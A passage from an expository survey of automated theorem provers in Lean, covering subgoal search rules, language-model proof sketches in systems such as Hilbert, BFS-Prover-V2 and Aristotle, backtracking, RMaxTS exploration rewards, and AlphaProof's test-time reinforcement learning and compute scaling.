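| Committing to a move | Plays a move, then searches again from the new position | Keeps one search tree until it finds a proof or the budget runs out | Dropped |

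## How do provers choose and invent subgoals?

When a tactic leaves several subgoals, AlphaProof searches the hardest one first, as an opponent would choose the reply that is hardest to answer. In chess, White can force mate in two if one first move works against every reply, so White's turns are OR nodes and Black's turns are AND nodes. A tactic that leaves three subgoals is like a White move that leaves Black three replies. The tactic fails if any subgoal is unprovable, just as the mate fails if Black has one good reply. *Aristotle*, Harmonic's paper on its prover of the same name, therefore treats proof search as a minimax problem.

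Proving a theorem is closer to solving a game, which means establishing the result under perfect play, than to playing it well. A prover has to prove every subgoal, so a finished proof corresponds to a complete winning strategy. In an actual game, AlphaZero's opponent plays only one reply to each move, so AlphaZero never has to answer the others and can play very well without having settled any position for certain.

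### Scoring a split

A search has to combine the values of several subgoals into one value for the tactic that created them. Suppose a goal allows two such tactics, Split X and Split Y. Split X leaves two subgoals that need 5 steps each, and the prover has a 0.6 chance of proving each one. Split Y leaves one subgoal that needs 1 step and another that needs 8, and the prover has a 0.9 chance of proving the first and a 0.5 chance of proving the second.

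| Rule | Split X | Split Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 10 | 9 | Y |
| Product of the chances | 0.36 | 0.45 | Y |
| Longest branch | 5 | 8 | X |
| Lowest chance | 0.6 | 0.5 | X |

Scoring a tactic by total steps measures the length of the finished proof, so every extra subgoal counts against the tactic. HyperTree Proof Search multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of being proved, which favors tactics that leave few subgoals, each likely to be provable. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, which favors tactics that split the work evenly, however many subgoals they leave.

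None of these rules is right in every situation. If a prover can work on all subgoals at once, the longest branch is a better estimate of the waiting time, while the total is closer to the amount of computation used. The product equals the true chance of success only if the subgoals succeed or fail independently, and often they don't. If both halves of X need the same technique, which the prover either has or lacks, they succeed or fail together, and X's chance is close to 0.6. X would then be the better split, because Y's chance can't exceed 0.5.

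### Which subgoal first?

The order in which a prover works on a tactic's subgoals matters mainly when the tactic is going to fail. If every subgoal is provable, the prover has to prove them all anyway.

Suppose two subgoals have a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of being proved, and an attempt on either takes 10 minutes. Starting with the hard one takes 15 minutes on average, because half the time the prover fails and doesn't need to try the other. Starting with the easy one takes 19 minutes. But starting with the easy one can be faster if it is much shorter, as in split Y. If an attempt takes one unit of time per step, whether or not it succeeds, starting with the easy subgoal takes 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 units on average, and starting with the hard one takes 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5.

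The search in *Aristotle* also accounts for uncertainty by choosing the subgoal with the lowest "lower confidence bound", which is the estimated value minus a margin for uncertainty. For example, it tries a subgoal valued at 0.7 with a margin of 0.3 (a bound of 0.4) before one valued at 0.6 with a margin of 0.05 (a bound of 0.55). AlphaProof's exploration bonus at AND nodes has the same effect.

Proof-number search, a method for solving games, goes after the cheapest refutation instead. Each node carries two counts. The proof number is the smallest number of open leaves that the search would have to prove in order to prove the node. The disproof number is the smallest number it would have to disprove in order to disprove the node. The counts follow simple rules:

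- An open leaf has a proof number and a disproof number of 1.
- An OR node takes the smallest proof number among its children and the sum of their disproof numbers.
- An AND node takes the sum of the proof numbers and the smallest disproof number.

Starting from the root, the search goes to the child with the smallest proof number at each OR node and to the child with the smallest disproof number at each AND node. Suppose a tactic leaves subgoals A and B. For A, the search has found three tactics that each leave one open goal, so A has proof number 1 and disproof number 3. For B, it has found one tactic that leaves two open goals, so B has proof number 2 and disproof number 1. The search enters B, because disproving either of those two goals would disprove B and rule out the original tactic.

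These counts need no neural network, but they treat all open goals as equally hard. Disproof numbers also suit chess better than Lean, because a chess program can check every legal move and establish that none works, whereas a prover never runs out of tactics to try. Aristotle gets around this by adding the negation of each single goal to its search tree, so it can devote part of the search to refuting a subgoal.

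### Several search rules in one prover

Pierre and colleagues tested several of these rules in Holophrasm on the same 200 Metamath theorems, leaving its networks unchanged. One rule, Product Propagation, gives an AND node the product of its children's values and an OR node the probability that at least one child succeeds, assuming independence. If X and Y were the only tactics for a goal, the goal's value would be 1 − (1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.45) = 0.65. The search follows the highest-valued tactic and then its lowest-valued subgoal, with no exploration bonus.

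Product Propagation proved 138 theorems with a limit of one minute and 500 passes through the tree, while PUCT proved 136 in the same time with up to 1,000 passes. The two tied when the limits rose to four minutes and 4,000 passes, and a mixture of both proved 144. These gaps are small, and the researchers tuned the mixture on the same 200 theorems they used to score it.

Proof-number search, which didn't use Holophrasm's estimates of provability, did worse than Product Propagation, and basing its initial counts on the networks didn't help. But the paper's description of the method swaps the two selection rules: the search picks the lowest disproof number at an OR node and the lowest proof number at an AND node. If the program did this too, the test is weak evidence about proof-number search.

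The choice of candidate steps mattered more than any of these rules. In the shallow, plain minimax search described earlier, considering more steps per goal added dozens of proved theorems, while searching one level deeper never added more than five.

### A prover with a real opponent

An AND node only imitates an opponent. Purgał and Kaliszyk (2021), in *Adversarial Learning to Reason in an Arbitrary Logic*, gave their prover a real one, which makes up the theorems:

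1. The adversary starts with a blank in place of a theorem and applies inference rules to it, as if it were proving something. Each rule fills in part of the blank. When no goals remain, the blank has become a theorem and the adversary's moves are its proof.
2. The prover receives the theorem without the proof, and applies rules from the same list.
3. The prover wins if it finds a proof, and the adversary wins if it doesn't.

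One network learns to play both prover and adversary by AlphaZero's method. When the prover loses, it also trains on the adversary's proof of the theorem. The adversary serves as the self-play opponent that theorem proving otherwise lacks, and the prover can start training without a collection of theorems.

Purgał and Kaliszyk compared this training with training on randomly constructed theorems. They tested both provers on problems written by people, in nine logical systems and the puzzle game Sokoban. At its best, the game-trained prover did better in six of the ten settings, worse in three, and equally well in one. Its largest gain was in S5, a logic of necessity and possibility, where it solved 24 problems and the other prover solved 4. In one standard system for first-order logic, it solved 39 and the other solved 42. In most of the logics, scores stopped improving after a few rounds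 of training. They acknowledge that dedicated provers are much stronger in their own domains.

They also describe how the game could go wrong. A hash function scrambles its input in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. The adversary can easily construct the theorem "some x has the hash y" by choosing x first and computing y, but a prover given only y has almost no chance of proving it. An adversary that discovered such theorems would win every game, and the prover would learn nothing useful. This didn't seem to happen in their experiments.

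### Subgoals that share a variable

All the rules above assume that the prover can treat subgoals separately. It can't if they share an undecided value, which Lean calls a metavariable. For example, trying to prove the false statement 5 ≤ 2 by transitivity gives the subgoals 5 ≤ m and m ≤ 2. Setting m = 5 proves the first and m = 2 proves the second, but no m satisfies both. A search that separated them would mark both as solved and treat 5 ≤ 2 as proved. The kernel would reject this proof, but until then every rule in the table would score the split as nearly finished. In terms of the game, the prover has to find one m that works for both replies.

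A search can separate the subgoals once their shared value is fixed. LeanTree, software by Kripner and colleagues, keeps together only the goals that share m, and splits them once a tactic has fixed its value. Aristotle's search separates goals less readily. If any goal that a tactic leaves contains a metavariable, the search keeps all of that tactic's goals together in one state.

The prover can avoid this difficulty by writing out the intermediate claims in full, for example 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5 instead of 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, but then it has to come up with the value 3.

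### Lemmas that the goal does not contain

In Lean, a prover can state an intermediate claim, or lemma, with the tactic `have`. The tactic leaves two subgoals: the claim itself, and the original goal with the claim as an extra hypothesis. Here it is in a proof of the earlier inequality, ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have key : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := by sorry
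  nlinarith [key]
```

The theorem doesn't mention a − b, so the prover has to invent it. A file with `sorry` in place of the claim's proof is called a proof sketch. Lean still accepts the file, which confirms that proving the claim is enough to finish the theorem.

In Lean, a subgoal stated with `have` becomes part of the proof state. Chess has no equivalent move. A player may plan to win a pawn before attacking the king, but the plan doesn't change the board. Lean accepts `have` with any well-formed statement, including false and irrelevant ones, so this tactic alone gives every state an unlimited number of possible moves.

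The right lemma can make the search much smaller. In the earlier example with eight tactics per state, there were about a billion paths ten tactics deep. A lemma that splits such a proof into two halves of five tactics leaves two searches of 32,768 paths each. But a prover can use up its whole search budget trying to prove a false lemma.

### Letting a language model write the sketch

Language models are trained on many proofs in ordinary language, so several teams use one to suggest lemmas and leave the details to a specialised prover. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) did this mainly to produce training data. The team prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to work through a problem in words and then write a Lean sketch made of `have` statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to fill in the missing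 proofs and could use earlier statements in the sketch as hypotheses for later ones.

The most useful problems were those that the small prover couldn't solve directly but could solve piece by piece. Ren and colleagues joined the pieces into a full proof, put DeepSeek-V3's reasoning before it, and trained a 671-billion-parameter model on a few hundred such examples, along with other proofs. They also used the subgoals as training problems. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which in its early stages reduced the reward for proofs that left out lemmas from the model's own plan.

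The finished DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a whole-proof prover. It plans in words, then writes the lemmas and their proofs in a single pass, without search. It solved 88.9% of the miniF2F test set with 8,192 attempts per problem, and 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts per problem. Kripner and colleagues report that some of the proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper are false positives caused by `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library.

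Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, kept the two models separate and let the system break subgoals into smaller subgoals. In its strongest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, works with Goedel-Prover-V2, a whole-proof prover with 32 billion parameters:

1. The prover makes four attempts at the theorem. Hilbert stops if Lean accepts one.
2. Otherwise, Gemini looks up related library theorems, writes a detailed proof in ordinary language, and turns it into a Lean sketch. It then restates every `have` as a separate theorem, and Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original.
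3. The prover makes four attempts at each subgoal.
4. If they all fail, Gemini judges whether the subgoal is true and properly stated. If not, Hilbert goes back and revises the sketch.
5. If the subgoal looks sound, Gemini tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages to correct mistakes. It abandons any failed proof longer than 30 lines.
6. Hilbert treats each subgoal that is still open as a new theorem and returns to step 2, up to five levels deep.

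One of the problems it solved comes from a 2002 American competition. If n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, show that n = 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model had failed on it in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert needed one level of decomposition, with these main claims:

- The sum equals (41n + 42) / 42n.
- Therefore 42n divides 41n + 42.
- If 41n + 42 = k · 42n, then k = 1.

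Therefore 42n = 41n + 42, so n = 42. The sketch introduces the expression 41n + 42 and the number k, which don't occur in the theorem, and the prover can then prove each claim. Hilbert solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F test problems and 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems.

*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BFS-Prover-V2, which adds a planner to a step-level prover. The planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes a list of `have` statements, and the system works through them in order. Many copies of the prover run best-first search on the same subgoal until one succeeds, and the subgoal then becomes a hypothesis for everything after it. If every copy exhausts its budget, the planner receives the subgoals proved so far and writes a new plan, often with smaller steps where the search got stuck. The copies all work on one subgoal at a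 time because a new plan could make the later ones useless. The system solved 95.1% of the miniF2F test set.

Aristotle's lemma pipeline runs on top of Monte Carlo tree search. A language model writes an informal proof, reorganises it into a series of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates their statements into Lean, correcting them when Lean reports errors. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas first, then the theorem with the lemmas available. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model keeps the lemmas that were proved and adds others.

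A failed lemma matters less in Aristotle than in Hilbert. Hilbert's sketch is an AND node, which means every subgoal must be proved, so if Hilbert can't prove one, it has to start over with a new sketch. Aristotle's lemmas are only suggestions, and the search may prove the theorem without some of them. The informal proof can also contain mistakes. On one 2025 IMO problem, the model confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, and the later formalisation repaired the argument.

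*Aristotle* reports formal solutions to five of the six problems at that Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The lemma pipeline and the tree search produced four of them, and a separate geometry program produced the fifth. People translated the problem statements into Lean. For this result, Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, ran many copies of the pipeline in parallel, and retrained the model on its own search attempts while working on the problems.

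### How much do the sketches add?

*Aristotle* says that the lemmas clearly improve on tree search alone but gives no figures. The published scores for BFS-Prover-V2 and Hilbert allow some comparisons. In the table, "prover alone" means the same prover without a sketch. Its score is the one for the largest number of attempts listed for it, except on PutnamBench and in the second row, where it is the prover's best published result.

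| System and language model | Benchmark | Prover alone | With sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | miniF2F | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Hilbert with Goedel-Prover-V2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | miniF2F | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| Hilbert with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | miniF2F | 75.0% | 98.4% |
| Hilbert with Goedel-Prover-V2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | PutnamBench | 13.4% | 70.0% |
| Hilbert with Goedel-Prover-V2, gpt-oss-120b | PutnamBench | 13.4% | 13.3% |

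The second and third rows suggest that success depends heavily on the sketch. The two provers score more than 17 points apart on their own, but less than one point apart with Gemini's sketches. Gemini alone doesn't match the combined results either. Varambally and colleagues cite a score of 49.1% for it on miniF2F, with 16,384 attempts per problem.

But the last row shows that decomposition alone isn't enough. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, replaced Gemini, Hilbert did no better on PutnamBench than the prover alone. The weaker model may write worse sketches. It also used fewer tokens, averaging about 2 million per PutnamBench problem by the researchers' count, compared with about 24 million in a run with Gemini. The 70.0% came from an exhaustive run with several retries per problem, and the researchers didn't track how much compute it used.

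Varambally and colleagues also varied how many levels of subgoals Hilbert could use on miniF2F. It solved 75% of the problems with none, 98.4% with two levels and 98.7% with three. The 75% is a weak baseline because the prover got only four attempts and no help from Gemini. A second version of the test is more informative because Gemini wrote sketches but left all the proofs of subgoals to the prover. The score still rose with every level, though it took more levels to reach similar scores. This is the best evidence among these systems that splitting problems itself helps, but each extra level also brought more attempts.

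BFS-Prover-V2's gain of nine points, or about 22 problems, has a similar weakness. Both of its scores count every problem solved across many runs, and Xin and colleagues don't say how the budgets compare.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has no version trained without subgoals, so the nearest comparison is between its two modes, one that plans in words before writing the proof and one that writes the proof directly. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 75.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts when it planned and 75.0% with 8,192 attempts when it didn't. Planned answers are about ten times as long, but the direct mode still generated about 25 times as much text in total. However, the planning mode had also received extra reinforcement learning, which may explain part of its advantage.

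More lemmas don't always make a better proof. One miniF2F problem defines a function f by f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1,000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) for n < 1,000, and asks for a proof that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 worked out one value of f after another in a proof of more than 2,000 lines, most of them `have` statements. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with the single tactic `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which gives the two rules to Lean's simplifier. BFS-Prover-V2 could run the simplifier and see the result, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had to write its whole proof without feedback.

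### Proof sketches as hierarchical plans

Ren and colleagues compare sketches to the subgoals of hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a system divides a long task into shorter ones and solves them separately. Similarly, someone planning a trip might decide to fly to Paris before working out how to reach the airport. AlphaZero, by contrast, searches only over single moves, and any longer plan is a sequence of those moves.

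Planning a proof in Lean is easier in some ways than planning a trip or a robot's actions. A proved lemma stays proved, whereas a robot may have to put down one object to pick up another. BFS-Prover-V2 and Aristotle can therefore throw out a failed plan and keep every lemma they have proved. Lean can also check in advance that the theorem follows if all the claims in a sketch hold, which is a stricter check than any travel plan allows.

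Lean can't check in advance whether proposed lemmas are true, and a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether a lemma is false or just hard to prove. Hilbert uses a language model to judge whether a lemma is true, BFS-Prover-V2 replans when its budget runs out, and Aristotle prompts its language model to consider both explanations when revising the lemmas.

These plans also lack the hardest-first order that AlphaProof and Aristotle's tree search use at AND nodes. BFS-Prover-V2 attempts its subgoals in the planner's order, since later ones may rely on earlier ones. It may therefore prove four easy lemmas before failing on the fifth. The four remain available for the next plan, but may not be useful there.

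Unlike AlphaZero's network, the planner in Hilbert and BFS-Prover-V2 doesn't learn from the searches. It is a general model that neither team trained to plan. Ren and colleagues did train a model on successful decompositions, and Varambally and colleagues name training on Hilbert's proofs and reasoning as future work.

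## How do provers backtrack and spend their search budget?

AlphaZero searches, plays a move, waits for the reply and then searches again from the new position. AlphaProof, as Hubert and colleagues describe it, grows one tree from the theorem in each attempt, without ever playing a move, until it finds a proof or a disproof or runs out of simulations.

### One tree for the whole proof

AlphaZero has to commit to each move because its opponent is waiting. In its match against Stockfish, it had one minute per move, and neither side could take a move back. A prover has no opponent, so it doesn't have to commit to a tactic before continuing its search. Hubert and colleagues compare proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment, where the search can keep every possible proof open until one is complete.

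A prover that committed to each tactic would often end up with a goal it couldn't prove. Suppose it searched for a while before each step, then fixed a tactic that kept the goal provable 95% of the time. After 20 tactics, the goal would still be provable in only 36% of attempts. A chess player can survive a slightly weak move if the opponent also makes mistakes, but a prover that has generalized 2 + 3 = 5 to 2 + x = 5 for arbitrary x can recover only by backtracking, because the new goal is false.

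Committing to each tactic in turn would also distribute the search budget badly. A prover that divided 4,000 simulations equally among the ten tactics of a proof would use 400 on each, even the obvious ones. If only one step is hard, a prover that keeps a single tree can pass quickly through the nine easy states and put most of its simulations beneath the hard one.

A prover can backtrack quickly because it saves the states it has visited. The search in *Reap* saves a Lean state at each node of its tree and restores it with Lean's own commands. AlphaProof's software can also resume from any earlier state. To try a different tactic 20 steps into a proof, the prover restores the state at that point and runs one tactic. Without the saved state, it would have to rerun the first 20 tactics before trying the new one.

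The search therefore backtracks by choosing a different branch in a later simulation. Every simulation starts at the theorem, and PUCT may select another branch if backup has lowered the value of the one the last simulation followed. The old branch stays in the tree with its statistics, so the search can return to it later. The finished proof contains only the tactics on the successful path.

AlphaZero backtracks in the same way while it searches for a move. But once it plays one, its analysis of the alternatives is no longer useful in that game.

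### When every unfinished proof scores zero

Switching branches helps only if the search has some way to rank them. Lean gives no reward until a proof is complete, so without a value function every branch has the same score of zero. AlphaProof ranks unfinished branches by estimating how many tactics they still need. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, had no value function and rewarded the search for reaching new states instead. (Their first author, Huajian Xin, is not the Ran Xin of BFS-Prover.)

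DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 is a whole-proof prover with 7 billion parameters. It can write proofs independently of each other, or it can work inside a tree search called RMaxTS. The name comes from RMax, an older exploration method that gives the maximum reward for any state not reached before. One pass of RMaxTS has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The search walks down the tree from the theorem. At each node it either moves to a child or stops to expand the node itself. Stopping has its own score and competes with the children.
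2. **Expansion.** The model receives the proof up to that node, with the current proof state in a comment, and writes the rest of the proof.
3. **Checking.** Lean runs the whole text. If the proof is complete, the search ends. Otherwise the search cuts the text at the first error, splits the valid part into tactics and adds them to the tree as a chain of nodes.
4. **Backup.** The pass earns a reward of 1 if it added at least one new node, and 0 if it didn't. The search records this reward at every node on the path it selected.

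In the earlier example, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P, a whole-proof prover that swaps the last two lines fails and starts its next attempt from scratch. After the same error, RMaxTS keeps the correct lines, `intro h` and `constructor`, and records a reward of 1. If it later expands the state after `constructor`, the model's input lists the open goals, Q and then P, and the model only has to write the last two lines.

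In RMaxTS, tactics that lead to the same state share a node, so a pass that only rewords earlier tactics earns no reward. RMaxTS stores code instead of Lean states, so Lean must rerun the earlier tactics on every pass.

New states become harder to find as the tree grows. A branch that earned many rewards early on may have nothing left to offer, but its average falls only slowly. RMaxTS therefore gives recent visits more weight. If an option has had n visits with rewards R₁ to Rₙ, its score is

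W / N + √(2 ln(ΣN) / N)

where W = Σ γⁿ⁻ᵗ Rₜ, N = 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, and ΣN adds up N for all the options at that node. The first term is a weighted average of the rewards, and the second is an exploration bonus. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 more visits. (AlphaProof's γ is also 0.99, but it discounts the remaining steps of a proof.)

Suppose a branch produced new states on each of its first 100 visits and none on the next 100. Its ordinary average is 0.50, but its discounted average is 0.27, so the search switches to other branches sooner.

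### What the reward for new states adds

Xin and colleagues compared RMaxTS with plain sampling, in which the same model writes each complete proof independently. They also removed parts of RMaxTS one at a time. The scores are for the miniF2F test set. All methods in a column had the same number of model outputs per problem.

| Method | 25,600 outputs | 102,400 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 58.4% | 60.2% |
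| Tree search without the reward for new states | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| RMaxTS with ordinary counts | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| RMaxTS without the proof state in the prompt | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Full RMaxTS | 59.6% | 62.7% |

At the larger budget, RMaxTS solved six more of the 244 problems than plain sampling, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. With 3,200 outputs per problem, the two methods were nearly equal, at 55.0% and 54.9%. Removing any one of the three parts eliminated most of the gain. Without the reward, only visit counts guided the search, which then did about as well as plain sampling.

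These differences are small. At 25,600 outputs the gap is 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 on each score, and the paper gives no margin of error for the larger budget. But RMaxTS also scored higher on the test set of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, with 25.3% against 23.7% at 25,600 outputs. It still scored higher on miniF2F, with 63.5% against 61.1%, when the team doubled the larger budget and split it between two styles of prompt.

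A tactic can create a new state without bringing the search closer to a proof, for example by adding the hypothesis 0 ≤ 1. RMaxTS has some protection against such steps because the model tries to finish the proof on every pass. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their search only explores, and they suggest training a critic to assess partial proofs and prune bad branches.

### One long search or several short ones?

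Within a single search, visit counts largely determine where the budget goes, through the exploration bonus and, in AlphaProof, progressive sampling. AlphaZero also uses the counts to choose a move, but AlphaProof doesn't need to, because its search ends at the first complete proof.

A prover can also abandon the whole tree and start again. GPT-f gained much more from extra attempts than from longer ones. In *Reap*, making each of 32 searches 16 times as long added less than three percentage points on miniF2F.

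AlphaProof's settings suggest one reason why restarts help. Progressive sampling adds new tactics so slowly that a search of 4,000 simulations considers at most 12 first tactics. Ten searches of 400 simulations sample 60 in total, although many will be duplicates. If the proof depends on an unlikely first tactic, the ten short searches have a better chance of finding it. They can also run in parallel on different machines.

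Restarts are less useful when a proof needs a large tree. If a short search solves a problem 10% of the time, eight independent short searches will solve it 57% of the time, and a single search eight times as long is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than that. But if the proof takes more simulations than a short search allows, no number of short searches will find it.

Hubert and colleagues describe longer searches and independent attempts as two ways to use more computing power. They report only the total computing time for their main results, so readers can't tell which of the two helped more.

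### Dividing the budget between problems

During training, AlphaZero gives every move the same number of simulations, while AlphaProof's matchmaker raises a statement's budget by 17% for each recent failure. At that rate, the budget takes 27 failures to rise from 250 simulations to the limit of 16,000 (ln 64 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26.5).

Those 27 failed attempts use about 100,000 simulations in total, more than six searches at the maximum budget would use. They are spread over a long period because the matchmaker selects a statement much less often after eight failures. Meanwhile, the network keeps learning from other problems, so a later attempt may succeed because the network has improved, not because the search is longer.

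Two other teams used simpler schemes. *Reap* raised the budget for all of its roughly 25,000 training problems at once, doubling it at each stage from 512 simulations to 8,192. Xin and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning problems in advance, keeping about 4,500 theorems that their model could prove on some attempts but not on others, and sampled 32 proof attempts for each. Their training method compares the attempts at the same theorem with each other, so a theorem contributes nothing to training if all 32 succeed or all 32 fail.

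### Training on variants of a single problem

Some theorems remain out of reach after long searches and many attempts. AlphaProof's last resort is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which repeats the training loop with a collection of problems made for one target theorem:

1. **Write variants.** Gemini, Google's language model, receives examples from a set of 791 problems paired with variants, and writes new variants of the target in Lean. Some are simpler or more general than the target, while others are possible lemmas, analogous problems or single steps of a proof. A separate program makes systematic small changes to the hypotheses and the goal.
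2. **Check and expand.** Lean discards variants that aren't well formed. Promising ones, such as those whose text closely resembles the target, serve as models for the next round. After up to 15 rounds, there are hundreds of thousands of different variants.
3. **Train a specialist.** A copy of AlphaProof's network starts from the weights it had at the end of the main training. It tries to prove or disprove the variants and the target, and learns from the attempts that succeed.
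4. **Stop at the target.** The matchmaker keeps assigning the target along with the variants. Once AlphaProof proves the target, the matchmaker drops it and all its variants.

For the earlier problem of proving ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2, a simpler variant could add the hypothesis a = b, and a more general one could be to prove ab ≤ c when a² + b² = 2c. A useful lemma would be that (a − b)² is never negative. Some variants can be false, such as ab ≤ 1/2 under the original hypothesis. AlphaProof can disprove that one with a = b = 1 and learn from the disproof.

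TTRL also addresses the lack of intermediate rewards. AlphaProof still gets no reward for the target until it proves it, but many of the variants are easier, and it can learn from those immediately. RMaxTS instead rewards reaching new states within a search and leaves the network unchanged.

The budgets also rise faster than in the main training. In the settings published by Hubert and colleagues, a TTRL search starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, so it reaches 16,000 after seven failures, compared with 27 in the main training. Mathlib and the main model's own output together supply a quarter of the training examples, up from the 10% that mathlib alone supplied before. This presumably helps the specialist retain what it had already learned.

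In chess, this would be like AlphaZero pausing a match in a difficult position to train on similar positions for several days. Hubert and colleagues cite earlier versions of this idea in games, including David Silver's 2009 thesis on computer Go.

### What more computing time buys

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof with four budgets:

| Method | Computing time per problem | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
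|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| TTRL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| TTRL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The times are averages over all problems in a benchmark. AlphaProof stops working on a problem once it solves it, so the hard problems took more time than average. At the largest budget, the 258 problems of formal-imo took about 129,000 TPU-days in total, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training.

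The 12-hour search had 360 times the budget of the two-minute search and solved 10 to 12 percentage points more of the problems, a gain of 1.2 points per doubling of the budget on formal-imo and 1.4 on PutnamBench-test. TTRL at its largest budget added another 15 to 17 points but used 1,000 times the computing time of the 12-hour search.

Hubert and colleagues write that TTRL often finds proofs that more search alone can't reach. Their results aren't enough to confirm this, because they don't include tree search alone with a comparable budget. If tree search had kept improving at the same rate up to 500 TPU-days, it would have reached about 56% on formal-imo and 53% on PutnamBench-test, only two or three points below TTRL, but it could also have levelled off long before that.

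The benefit of more computing time varied greatly by subject. Hubert and colleagues give these solve rates for formal-imo:

| Computing time per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with TTRL | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Longer searches helped most in number theory, where the solve rate rose by nearly 23 percentage points before TTRL began. In combinatorics, they raised the solve rate by about two points, and four out of five problems remained unsolved even with TTRL.

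AlphaZero also plays better with more time. It gained more from extra time than Stockfish did in chess, and Silver and colleagues found the same in shogi against Elmo, a champion program. They add that frequent draws compress the rating scale in chess. Search helps much more in some games than in others. It added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, but MuZero soon stopped improving on Atari games as it searched more.

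These rating gains are hard to compare with AlphaProof's gains in solve rate, because a rating can rise with any small improvement in play, whereas a solve rate rises only when the prover completes another proof. Search sizes are easier to compare. AlphaZero examined almost five million chess positions in the minute it had for each move. AlphaProof's longest searches in the main training ran 16,000 simulations for an entire theorem, partly because steps in Lean are slow.

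Games also provide evidence on the value of more training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style players for Hex on boards of different sizes. According to the summary in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the players' ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size. TTRL resembles this kind of scaling at least as much as longer thinking time, because most of its effort goes into improving the network.

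### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof used low-compute searches to narrow down candidate answers and test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) to find proofs. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each, and the correct answer was always among them.

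AlphaProof then tried to refute the candidates, searching for at most ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6. Hubert and colleagues report that it went on to prove all three problems, with two to three days of TTRL for each. They don't report trying several days of ordinary search on the same problems, so the contest results don't show whether TTRL was necessary.

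AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 6, which were algebra, and problem 2, which was number theory. Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. AlphaProof did not solve problems 3 and 5, which were both combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the combined score as 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. The human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

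## How much of the provers' success comes from tree search?

Google DeepMind tested a far simpler prover than AlphaProof, in which a general language model edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's errors and edits again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that this loop proved nine open research problems, while AlphaProof's tree search, running alone, proved none of them.

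Search can help a prover while it works on a theorem, by finding proofs the network would miss on its own, and during training, by supplying proofs for the network to learn from. Most published tests measure only the first kind of help.

### The best case for each view

Search lets a prover backtrack after a mistake, and a prover that can't backtrack will rarely finish a long proof. AlphaGo Zero's network played far worse without search, even after long training to imitate the search. A language model that keeps revising a single file also tends to stick to its first idea. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) presents tree search as a natural remedy because it keeps several partial proofs open at once.

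The case against search is that a strong enough model can do most of this exploring by reasoning in words. It can consider an approach, notice a flaw and drop it before writing any Lean, and the compiler catches many of the flaws it misses. In the Rocq trial, Claude Opus 4.6 proved most of the theorems with only a compiler as a tool. Elaborate search has also added little in some direct tests. BFS-Prover did well without a value function or MCTS, and RMaxTS barely beat plain sampling. A simple loop between a general model and a compiler also improves whenever a better model comes out, whereas a specialised prover needs retraining.

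Each argument can be correct for some provers. Search has more mistakes to correct when the policy is weak, and *Reap* shows that the number can change quickly during training.

### What Reaper-1 gains from its search

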